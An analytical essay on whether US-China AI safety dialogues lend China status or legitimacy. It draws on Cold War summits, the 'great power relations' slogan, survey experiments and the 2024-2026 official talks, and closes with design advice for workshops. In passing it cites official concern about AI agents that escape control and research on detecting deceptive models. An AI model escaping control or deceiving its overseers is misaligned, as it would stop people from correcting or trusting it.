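In June 2018, Kim Jong Un became the first North Korean leader to meet a sitting US president. In Singapore, he shook hands with Trump for photographers in front of a row of alternating American and North Korean flags. North Korea was poor, isolated and under heavy UN sanctions. Apart from its nuclear weapons, it had almost nothing that would have earned it such treatment, so the photograph was a large part of what Kim gained.

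China's status depends less on being engaged. If Washington canceled every AI meeting, foreign ministries would still have to deal with one of their largest trading partners, and programmers would still download Chinese models. China also has less room to rise than a state ranked 120th, which could pass dozens of others after one successful summit. As the second-ranked state, China can rise only by overtaking the United States, and a discussion of model testing won't achieve that.

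A peer can still narrow the gap, or persuade others that the leading state now regards it as an equal. Russia and China have both sought written recognition as equals.

### What Moscow wanted in 1972

By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. In April 1971 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told a Party congress that nobody could now settle an important international question without the Soviet Union or against its wishes. Soviet leaders still wanted the Americans to acknowledge them as equals.

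The Soviet Union gained American recognition as an equal at the Moscow summit in May 1972. Three days after signing two agreements to limit nuclear arms, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed 12 "Basic Principles" of relations between their countries. The two governments agreed to base their relations on sovereignty, equality and noninterference in each other's internal affairs. They would recognize each other's security interests on the basis of equality, and neither would seek advantages at the other's expense. They also disclaimed any special rights in world affairs, which was meant to reassure other countries.

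Brezhnev had given a draft to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, during a secret visit the month before. Soviet officials cared a great deal about the text, while Nixon and Kissinger treated it mostly as a statement of good intentions. That difference is the best evidence for the view that a peer can still gain status from being engaged, because a government whose missiles had already made it a superpower went to some trouble to obtain a few sentences about equality.

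The sentences did not bring the Soviet Union much deference. During the Middle East war of October 1973, Brezhnev proposed sending a joint American and Soviet force and warned that Moscow might otherwise act alone. The United States rejected the idea and put its forces on higher alert. Kissinger then kept the Soviet Union at the margins of the peace negotiations as far as he could. Congress made normal trade terms depend on freer emigration, which Moscow considered interference in its internal affairs. The Soviet Union supported Cuban troops in Angola, which Americans saw as the kind of advantage-seeking that Brezhnev had renounced. In March 1976, President Gerald Ford announced that he would stop using the word "détente".

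Nixon also gained from the summit. He was the first US president to visit Moscow, and he won reelection by a landslide that November. The governments that had not been invited arguably had the most reason to complain. Some West European officials, and China's leaders, feared that the two superpowers would make decisions affecting their countries without consulting them.

An AI agreement could include similar language on equality without making any model safer. Critics who worry about status should therefore read the preamble closely, because a promise there to respect the other side's security interests could matter more to them than a procedure for reporting accidents.

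### The "new type of great power relations"

China's leaders have looked for comparable language since at least 2009. That November, Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao issued a joint statement that called respect for each other's "core interests" extremely important. Within about three months, Obama had approved an arms sale to Taiwan and met the Dalai Lama. Beijing, which counts Taiwan and Tibet among its core interests, protested and suspended military exchanges. The two leaders' January 2011 joint statement left the phrase out.

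The political scientist William Wohlforth calls this a "status dilemma". Two states may each be content with the rank the other is willing to give them and still compete because they misread each other's statements. A vague compliment can therefore do more harm than saying nothing. In 2009 the Americans probably meant the phrase to reassure a rising power, while Beijing expected it to affect what Washington did about Taiwan.

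Xi Jinping proposed a "new type of great power relations" when he visited Washington in February 2012 as vice president. *Not-So-Empty Talk* (Erickson and Liff 2014) notes that respect for core interests was one of the four elements he listed. By the time Xi met Obama at Sunnylands in June 2013, he had reduced the idea to three points: no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect (which now included respect for core interests), and mutually beneficial cooperation.

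According to Brookings' *Chinese Enthusiasm and American Cynicism*, Beijing hoped that American support for the phrase "great power" would put China on the same level as the United States, since the phrase referred mainly, if not only, to those two countries. American support would also imply that Washington accepted China's core interests, including its territorial claims. At home, Xi could strengthen national pride and his own power by showing that the only superpower respected China.

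US officials at first went along with much of this. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, called in November 2013 for the two countries to "operationalize" the concept, and Obama spoke of a "new model of relations" in March 2014. According to Erickson and Liff, the administration took the phrase to mean cooperating where interests overlapped and managing differences where they didn't. John Kerry, the secretary of state, said that actions, not words, would define the new model.

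Erickson and Liff considered this a serious mistake. They argued that the phrase gave China great-power status while asking nothing in return, and that each repetition made matters worse. They wanted the United States to offer status on condition that China treated its neighbors well and supported international rules. They also thought Xi was already using the idea against Japan. In September 2012 Xi told the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, that the two countries had reached an "important consensus" about their relationship. He then asked the United States to stay out of the dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

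Obama eventually stopped using the phrase "new type of major-country relationship." According to Brookings, he never mentioned the concept on his visit to Beijing in November 2014, but China's official news agency reported that he was willing to lift the relationship to a higher level. If foreign readers believed the report, Beijing gained some of the status his endorsement would have given it.

There is little sign that China lost rank after Obama declined to repeat Xi's slogan. Four months later, in March 2015, Britain announced that it would join China's new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, although Washington had urged its allies to stay out. Germany, France and Italy soon followed. These countries deferred to China because they wanted a share in Asian infrastructure business and good relations with a large economy.

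The language also failed to protect China when an American official used it again. In Beijing in March 2017, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson spoke of nonconflict, nonconfrontation, mutual respect and "win-win" cooperation, closely matching Xi's formula. Chinese newspapers praised his remarks. That December, the Trump administration's national security strategy described China as a power that wanted to challenge American influence, and the trade war began the next year.

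Erickson and Liff have good evidence that Beijing wanted the phrase and hoped to use it. They offer much less evidence on whether any third government ranked China higher because of it. Their worry about expectations seems better founded, because Chinese officials who believed that Washington had accepted China's core interests might have taken greater risks over disputed islands.

### Why a peer might gain little

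Some American officials have already granted China the rank it wanted. In October 2025, before meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump announced on social media that "the G2" would soon convene, using a name for a world led by the United States and China. No AI dialogue was under way at the time. A panel of officials comparing tests for dangerous models can hardly give China more status than Trump's post did.

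The state that engages a rival may gain status too. When Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi met him at the airport, which Xi had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi was returning the courtesy after Trump had received him in Washington in September. If an airport welcome confers status, both leaders have received it.

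Refusing to talk can also raise a rival's status. The United States discusses AI with dozens of governments, so if it excluded only China, everyone could see that it feared China. An official in Jakarta might take the exclusion as better evidence of China's importance than another joint photograph. The effect depends on the reason for refusing. A government that declines a meeting because the last one produced nothing looks busy with other work, but if it declines because meeting would make the rival look like an equal, it more or less admits that the two are close in status.

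These arguments don't apply equally to every audience. A Chinese official, like Brezhnev, may value an American acknowledgment even if other foreign governments consider it obvious. Beijing is also sensitive to being left out. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). A government entirely sure of its rank might have been less bothered, although the agreement also threatened Chinese companies' business.

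### Whether citizens care about rank

Status could matter to a rival's leaders if it made them more popular at home, even if it brought no deference abroad. *International Status Concerns and Domestic Support for Political Leaders* (Kathleen Powers and Jonathan Renshon, 2023) found in survey experiments that Americans' concern about their country's standing affects how they judge their leader. The finding may not apply to China, where citizens are less able to read criticism of their leaders or vote for someone else, and already rate their government highly in surveys.

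*International Status and National Pride*, a working paper (Ward 2023), sets out the doubts about this line of research. Jonathan Mercer has argued that international prestige is largely an illusion and that leaders who compete for it misunderstand what others think. Other skeptics, including Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, question whether the public responds much to changes in a country's position. In their view, a president may care about summit seating for reasons unrelated to voters.

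Ward's own evidence goes against the skeptics. In surveys from many countries, he found that people were more likely to report strong national pride if their country ranked high in diplomatic exchange or had recently risen. Americans who thought their country's position in the world had worsened were less likely to feel proud of how things were going. In experiments, Americans who imagined or reflected on a decline in US status expressed less pride in being American than those who considered a stable or rising position.

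Ward acknowledges a weakness in each of the three kinds of evidence. Counting embassies is a poor measure of status, people who already feel gloomy about their country may conclude that it has declined, and nobody knows how long a change measured in an online survey lasts. But the weaknesses differ, and all three kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. The evidence also fits Tan and colleagues' finding that Chinese citizens felt less national pride after reading about their country's failures abroad.

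Ward's experiments are only weak evidence about the effects of AI talks. Ward asked people to consider a change in their country's position in the world, and news that Chinese officials have compared testing methods with foreign counterparts is much less dramatic. Even if the talks made citizens prouder of their country, its leader would benefit only if they gave the government credit.

Another survey experiment, from the first wave of COVID-19, is more useful for judging a single symbolic act. Researchers told Americans about a small donation of foreign aid, sometimes from a country that people did not think of as a donor. After reading about Chinese aid to the United States, participants rated China higher. They also thought better of India, which had no part in the donation, presumably because they saw both countries as newer donors. Their view of Britain, a long-established donor, did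 not change.

News of Indian aid narrowed the gap between India and both the United States and Britain. The new donors gained respect, but no single donation changed the order in which participants ranked the countries.

The research's main point about measurement also applies to AI talks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that foreign officials give the United States 90 points for status and China 80, and that a summit on AI raises China to 84.

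| Effect on the United States | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summit | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| No effect | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Allies are relieved that Washington is managing the danger | 94 | 84 | 10 |
| The meeting looks like an admission of weakness | 86 | 84 | 2 |

A survey that covered only China would record the same four-point gain in each case. Critics who show that China's image improved after a meeting therefore also need to ask about the United States, and about countries such as Japan that might look less important when two larger countries confer without them.

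The aid researchers also found that unusual acts are more likely to change status, so official AI talks should have less effect over time. The first meeting, in 2024, was a novelty, but by late 2026 it had become fairly routine for American and Chinese leaders to discuss AI.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials well below cabinet rank held the first round in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement, and neither side said much about equality in its own account of the meeting. The Americans reported that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese reported that they had objected to US technology restrictions and supported a leading role for the United Nations.

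No second round followed under Biden. But when he and Xi met in Peru that November, they agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was more important than anything from Geneva, and they reached it without an active AI dialogue.

Official talks resumed after the Beijing summit of May 2026, at a much higher level than in Geneva. When Bessent met the vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that September, the two governments' delegates were of comparable rank. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (星島日報 [Sing Tao], 2026) reports that Bessent said the new channel would include an emergency hotline, and that the two sides wanted to reach a common view of dangers such as AI agents that escape control.

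Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later turned this into a formal commitment. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both governments' statements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both also announced a channel for reporting incidents.

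CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the White House's statement that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept calling the technology AI. Trump had chosen the new term because he disliked the old one. If Xi did agree to it, he did not make his officials use it, at least in English. Adopting another leader's vocabulary is a small act of deference, and Beijing seems to have avoided it, just as Obama avoided Xi's slogan in 2014.

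Both governments then prepared for another exchange in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that they were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' meeting. On November 10, Bessent said at a dinner in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

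Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19. Bessent afterward described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. It extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other major military actions, but nobody has published rules for carrying it out. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi saying more generally that the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention a military agreement.

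Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. A photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin on November 24, 2026, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, they announced a principle about military AI but no shared tests or definition of a serious incident.

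### Two accounts of the same relationship

The governments' own words show how much each was willing to say about the other's standing.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship | Bessent wanted a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". | Xi described "two major countries" whose relationship rests on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". |
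| The purpose of AI talks | They should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between "our two systems". | They should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. |
| Wider AI rules | Trump opposed global regulation. | Xi called for more cooperation on safety. |
| Who is ahead | American companies need to keep their technological lead. | Xi's reported remarks did not rank the two countries' AI. |

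The Chinese word for "reciprocity" in Xi's formula, *duideng*, can also mean being on an equal footing. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, used the formula at the same New York dinner where Bessent spoke. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), used *duideng* both in that formula and for the two countries' matching tariff cuts. The two sides can therefore appear to agree on reciprocity when an American trade official hears a promise of equal tariff treatment and a Chinese reader sees a statement about equal rank.

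China's account of the New York talks also echoes Xi's earlier slogan. Its commerce ministry said that mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation had guided the talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the state broadcaster 央视新闻. Xi had offered Obama nearly the same list in 2013. In Shenzhen, he told Trump that they had found the right way for "two major countries" to get along. Beijing evidently still wants this language, but it applies it to the whole relationship, including tariffs and Taiwan, and not just to AI talks.

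The strongest hint of parity in the AI talks came from an American, Bessent, who said that the dialogue could show how "two nations" might reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". That wording puts China among the leaders, which is close to what Beijing wanted from Obama, and a critic could fairly object to it. But Bessent gave the same audience no reason to think that the United States had accepted equality in AI itself, and AsiaOne reported that, after Shenzhen, he described China's chipmakers as "probably many years behind".

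In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Chinese commentary also suggests that Beijing does not want its AI talks with the United States to be exclusive in every respect. In September 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed three tasks for the November talks: agreeing on how to classify AI risks, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and placing AI governance in a wider framework. It said China should participate fully in that discussion and other countries should also be heard. China presents itself as a spokesman for poorer countries, so it gains from meeting the United States as an equal only if it doesn't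 seem to have left those countries behind.

### After the leaders have met

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November and expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A foreign minister who has watched Trump receive Xi at the White House won't learn anything more about China's rank from a university workshop. The professors who attend can't adjust American policy to suit China.

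Unofficial talks may have had slightly more symbolic importance between the Geneva meeting and the Beijing summit, because they were then among the few visible contacts on AI. If official talks broke down again, journalists might describe a dialogue between scientists as the last open channel, and its participants might seem to be standing in for diplomats. Even then, the dialogue would mostly show that some Americans wanted to keep talking while their government did not.

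Now that the leaders meet openly, unofficial participants can contribute mainly by working out details. Yuyuan Tantian's article drew on conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, participants in unofficial US-China dialogues, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who thought his state could move faster than Washington. The article presented them as people who could help the official talks work. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) similarly covered a discussion at the Brookings Institution. Such coverage may help an expert's career, but it presents the experts as advisers to a relationship the two governments have already established.

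Organizers who still worry about status can easily change the format. Calling a meeting a "US-China summit" and seating two equal delegations across a table copies the parts of diplomacy that suggest parity. If the same American and Chinese researchers sit in alphabetical order among colleagues from Singapore, Japan and Brazil, they can still compare the same tests, and nobody will be able to tell from a photograph which countries are the most powerful.

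## Whether legitimacy given at one level spreads to the others

When a Chinese professor gives an impressive talk at a foreign workshop, other participants may come to respect the professor. Critics of engagement often assume that this respect spreads to the professor's institute, then to China's AI program and finally to its government, while defenders tend to assume that it stays with the professor. They disagree about spillover, in which the legitimacy of one person or body affects the legitimacy of others associated with it.

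### From a scientist to a government

Respect for the professor extends to the government only if an audience sees the professor as representing the institute, and the institute as representing the state. Most people won't think of either connection unless a politician, a newspaper or a television presenter makes it for them.

People are more likely to think that a director represents an institute than that a doctoral student does. Fame also matters. Far more foreign computer scientists have heard of Andrew Yao than of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which he leads, so the institute probably gains some respect from his reputation.

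Many American legislators already connect Chinese AI companies with the state. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared them to Huawei's network equipment and warned about technology developed "under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party". One annex covers state support for Chinese developers, and another covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. A reader who accepts this will connect a company's engineer with Beijing but is unlikely to admire Beijing, so the connection mostly spreads suspicion. Legitimacy should spread most among people who see a laboratory as part of the state and also like the state. Many of them live in China, where most citizens already rate the government highly.

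Critics sometimes link scientists to their government. After Bernie Sanders's public discussion with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, wrote that the two were "not independent academics" but regular voices in Chinese state media. It cited a 2022 article by Zeng in the state-run *China Daily* that used Xi Jinping's phrase about a "community with a shared future for mankind". The article is fair evidence that Zeng has promoted Beijing's policy, but not that his remarks to Sanders about superintelligence came from Beijing.

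A theory from management research suggests why a few such voices can matter. *Legitimacy-as-Feeling* (Haack, Pfarrer and Scherer, 2014) discusses international schemes such as the UN Global Compact, whose member companies promise to respect human rights and protect the environment. Most people know little about these schemes, so they judge a scheme's legitimacy by how they feel about a member they have heard of, rather than by evaluating the scheme itself. Experts, who do study the schemes, influence that judgment by publicizing the best or worst members.

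In that example, feelings spread upward because the companies are better known than the scheme. With Chinese AI, the government is usually better known than the laboratory. A French voter who has never heard of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence probably has an opinion of China's government, and would judge the academy by that opinion. By the same reasoning, respect for the academy would do little for the government's reputation. Haack and his co-authors illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it statistically, and they were not writing about governments. Still, the theory gives a reason to doubt that foreign publics who credit a Chinese laboratory would naturally extend that credit to the state.

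Credit and blame can also pass between organizations just because their names are similar. A foreign official who confuses the Shanghai AI Laboratory with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute could credit the institute with the laboratory's safety tests, or blame the laboratory for the institute's security ties.

### How discredit spreads

In January 2009, a coalition of 80 civil society organizations accused the oil company PetroChina, a member of the Global Compact, of failing to oppose human rights abuses in Darfur. According to Haack and colleagues, the accusation also damaged the Compact. They expect very bad news to have more effect than equally strong good news, but mildly good news to have more effect than mildly bad news. If they are right, years of uneventful workshops could slightly improve the reputation of everyone involved, but the host could lose that gain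 in a week if a newspaper reported that a participating laboratory had helped the police track dissidents.

Ending a relationship can limit the damage. The Compact had expelled more than 4,000 companies by September 2013. It was widely praised for expelling one of them, the Lithuanian company Lifosa, which had imported phosphate from Western Sahara and refused to talk to local communities. The organizers of an AI dialogue could announce in advance what conduct would lead them to drop a partner.

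An invitation to Chinese participants can also discredit the person who made it. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent comparing Sanders's invitation to consulting former Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez on how to run the American economy. Bessent was attacking Sanders's judgment, not Xue's or Zeng's scientific work.

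Guest and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that a badly managed dialogue could reduce the influence of the people most worried about AI safety, and they treat this as a problem for organizers to solve. If an American engineer returns from a dialogue in Beijing and her managers start to doubt her loyalty, they may also stop listening when she urges them to delay a risky model. Officials may also suspect participants of conducting foreign policy without permission, which could harm safety researchers who never attended. The dialogue itself can become suspect, as Pugwash did when President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance to avoid political attacks.

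The penalty varies with the audience. In *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), a press release from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, members of the party publicly supported the kind of contact that many of their opponents distrust. Visiting Beijing might therefore make some congressional offices less willing to meet with a researcher and others more willing.

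Whether legitimacy spreads also depends on what participants say. SCSP reported that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed proposals by American AI leaders to slow development as "fearmongering". Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. A joint statement supporting a slowdown could therefore have hurt its signatories' standing with both governments, while a paper on detecting faulty models would probably have drawn no objections.

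### The nationality of a UN leader

The best available test of spillover from a person to a state comes from research on international organizations. Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs*, surveyed 533 people in Brazil and 537 in France. They chose Brazil because it is relatively friendly to China and France because it is more skeptical. On a five-point scale, French participants rated the threat from China at 3.25 on average, and Brazilian participants rated it at 2.22.

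Each participant read a short article about the election of a new head of a UN body. Arias and Hulvey randomly varied whether the new head was Chinese, American or Swiss, with the Swiss version as the baseline. To make the leader's nationality hard to miss, they highlighted the important words and asked participants to summarize the article. Participants then answered questions about China, the United States and the UN.

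In France, reading about a Chinese head raised trust in China by about six percentage points and support for cooperation with China by a similar amount. Participants also became more willing to accept Chinese aid and infrastructure projects, but their support for diplomacy with China did not change. In Brazil, most effects were positive but too small to be statistically significant. The exception was support for China being the world's most powerful country in ten years, which rose by seven points.

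The UN's perceived legitimacy was about nine points lower under a Chinese head than under a Swiss one (about ten points lower in France and seven in Brazil). An American head lowered it by about five points overall, though the effect was not significant in Brazil alone. American leadership did not significantly improve the reputation of the United States.

These results are the strongest support for the critics in the research on spillover. The articles differed only in one person's nationality, but this changed what French participants thought of China. However, that person held a post that governments compete for. During its campaign to lead the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, China forgave $78 million of debt owed by Cameroon, whose candidate then withdrew. A visiting scientist has not won a comparable election, and most people don't read an article about the visit and summarize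 it, as participants did with these articles.

The experiment had only about 180 people per group in each country, and Arias and Hulvey asked their questions immediately, so the effect may have faded within days. They suggest that China gained more in France because its reputation there had more room to improve. This is plausible, but with groups this small, the difference between the two countries could also be due to chance. A French participant who trusts China a little more may still consider its government illegitimate.

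China's better reputation did not seem to give it control of UN agencies. Arias and Hulvey asked 200 people who had worked for UN agencies to choose between possible projects, and the nationality of their imagined boss had no significant effect on the choices. Data on 12,481 real projects from 11 agencies between 1988 and 2022 showed little sign that Chinese leaders had directed benefits toward China's partners. If a Chinese official led an international AI safety body, the appointment might improve Beijing's reputation and damage the body's without much changing what the staff did.

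Beijing nevertheless wants a good reputation. In *How “America First” Aids China’s Global Influence*, Hulvey (2025) describes China's work in the UN as part of an effort to present itself as a "responsible power". Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, notes that both governments might hold AI talks to look responsible while intending to do nothing.

Whether a state keeps the good image it gains from engagement depends on what else people hear about it. Han, Han and Zhang (2025) tested this on Americans in *How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism*. Participants who read only about China's contributions to international bodies saw China as less threatening. But when the experiment also drew attention to China's authoritarianism, participants saw the contributions as an attempt to undermine the international order, which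 reinforced their sense of threat.

The same news of cooperation can therefore help or hurt Beijing, depending on what else the coverage mentions. If critics persuade American newspapers to mention censorship whenever they report on AI talks, the talks may make China look worse to American readers. Chinese state television will leave the censorship out, so this protection against legitimizing Beijing applies mainly in countries with a critical press.

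### What organizers can change

Organizers decide much of what outsiders see, including the guest list. If they withhold participants' names, journalists can't easily connect a scientist with a state, and propagandists have no well-known participants to publicize. Guest and colleagues don't think organizers could or should hide the names from governments, so withholding them from the public mainly protects participants from public attacks. But scientists can't gain credibility from work that nobody knows they did, and readers have less reason to trust anonymous advice. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only the participants who would benefit from publicity, and saying openly that others attended.

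Openness can make a meeting's advice more acceptable. Paul Berg, the main organizer of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, because the public could not dismiss them as the product of a secret meeting. An AI workshop that finds a better way to detect deceptive models also does more good if developers everywhere can read about it. Organizers can publish the method without a photograph or list of the participants, though other researchers will then have to test it before they trust it.

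A joint statement gives a government's press office foreign signatures and sentences to quote. Developers in each country can also learn from it that experts in the other share their concerns, which may make them less afraid of being the only ones to slow down and take precautions. A host can instead publish its own account, as Thornton and Sparkman (2026) did in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* after a meeting of American and Chinese experts that May. They described what "participants" and "both sides" thought, and only the two of them signed it. Beijing would have trouble presenting such an account as endorsed by American experts, but readers have to trust the hosts to describe the Chinese side's opinions accurately.

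Guest and colleagues recommend meeting in relatively neutral places such as Singapore and Switzerland. A meeting in Beijing lets local officials give the opening speech and choose the backdrop. But the scientists who agreed on red lines there in 2024 could present them to senior Chinese officials the next day, which would have been harder to arrange in Geneva. Moving the meeting abroad to avoid propaganda may mean losing the audience that most needed to hear the results.

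Adding countries plays down parity and can make participants seem less disloyal, since attending an international workshop sounds more ordinary than meeting a rival. But larger groups have more trouble agreeing, and the choice of countries can create a new imbalance. By one count that Guest and colleagues cite, the ten leading producers of AI research were the United States, seven clear US allies, India and China. A workshop that invited experts from all ten could look to Beijing like eight countries on one side and China alone on the other.

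Two-country meetings can achieve enough to justify their symbolism. The Brookings Institution and a center at Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, the dialogue helped prepare the official talks in Geneva. A rotating group from 15 countries might have struggled to build the same familiarity.

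Signatures and logos also give credit to different parties. If a professor signs a testing standard as an individual, readers must judge whether the professor's university supports it. A logo shows that the university does, and gives it credit even if nobody there does any further work. However, a laboratory that puts its logo on a standard has made a promise that outsiders can hold it to, while an individual's signature commits only the signer. Logos are therefore most useful on a document that lists what each institution will do and by when. They mainly advertise the institutions when they appear on a general statement about the importance of safety.

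A connection that gives a government prestige can also carry warnings. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues to rate 12 possible topics for government talks. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of leading to progress, while the other group was more hopeful about nearly all 12. The groups were tiny, but the gap suggests that experts can leave a workshop too confident about what governments will accept. Kimmel wants officials to get closer to the unofficial dialogues. That would probably make the dialogues more useful, and would also make an audience more likely to see the participants as representatives of their states.

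### The same dialogue in two versions

Suppose 12 researchers, some from a rival state's main AI laboratory, want to spend three days comparing ways to detect when a model behaves abnormally. Guest and Williams list such methods among the topics that experts can discuss with little risk of helping a rival build more dangerous systems. The researchers could meet in either of two ways.

In the closed version, they meet in Singapore and a foundation pays. Their governments know who is there, but the press does not. Afterward they publish a short technical note without logos or a group photograph.

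In the public version, the state laboratory co-hosts the meeting in the rival's capital. A minister opens it in front of the participants' national flags, the laboratory's director reads a joint statement, and state television covers the ceremony. The researchers then hold the same technical sessions in another room.

The Beijing Academy's part in the 2024 dialogue shows that a state laboratory is a realistic co-host. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes such international work as probably the academy's main contribution to AI safety.

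| Object and audience | Closed workshop | Public ceremony | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, at home | No effect, because citizens don't hear of it | Little or no gain | Evidence from Chinese experiments in which good news about other projects did not raise satisfaction |
| Government, abroad | No effect | A small gain where the press reports only the cooperation, and possibly a loss where it also reports repression | Evidence from the experiments on international bodies, which described more important roles |
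| AI program, at home | Little effect outside the laboratory | Somewhat more public support for the program's safety work | Inference from an experiment in which foreign praise raised support for Chinese aid |
| AI program, abroad | Specialists think better or worse of it, depending on the results | The same among specialists, with a possible gain among officials who see only the statement | Inference |
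| Laboratory, at home | A small gain if its staff report useful results | A larger gain with ministries, especially if it has competitors | Inference, with some support from the history of the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Laboratory, abroad | More invitations from the institutes involved | More invitations generally, but closer attention to any police or military work | Inference, though the Beijing Academy's blacklisting shows that safety contacts offer limited protection |
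| Scientists, at home | A small gain with any officials they brief | A larger gain while the government approves of the talks, and greater exposure if it changes its mind | Inference |
| Scientists, abroad | Respect from the other participants | Wider fame, but more suspicion that they speak for the state | Evidence from the reaction to Sanders's guests, which is a single case |

The ceremony creates all the connections needed for legitimacy to spread before the researchers have discussed any tests. The laboratory is linked to its scientists because it co-hosts the event, and to the government through the minister. State television makes both links public.

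In a hypothetical example, 400 of every 1,000 citizens hear about the ceremony. If nine in ten of them connect the scientists with the laboratory, and nine in ten of those connect the laboratory with the government, 324 people make both connections. If only 10 in 1,000 hear about the closed workshop, and half make the connection at each step, two or three people make both.

Those 324 people don't necessarily think better of their government, since a ceremony about model testing is unlikely to impress citizens more than the Belt and Road did in Tan and colleagues' experiments. The laboratory has more to gain, because it mainly needs to impress the few officials who control its budget, and they may well attend the ceremony. A critic worried about the effect on the public should therefore look first at the effect on the laboratory.

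The ceremony also creates problems for the visitors. An American researcher who appears on foreign state television beside a minister will face more questions at home than one who spent three days in meetings at a Singapore hotel. If that researcher was the most likely to persuade an American company to adopt the new tests, the ceremony could make the dialogue less useful for safety even if it did not help the rival government.

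The technical note from the closed version may get little attention because it has no famous names on it, and officials in the rival's capital may never read it. An organizer who needs to reach those officials could keep the meeting in the capital and ask the scientists to brief them privately, without the minister's speech or the cameras. Having several universities co-host instead of the state laboratory would spread any prestige more widely. The laboratory's engineers could still attend, since the tests require people who have worked on advanced models.
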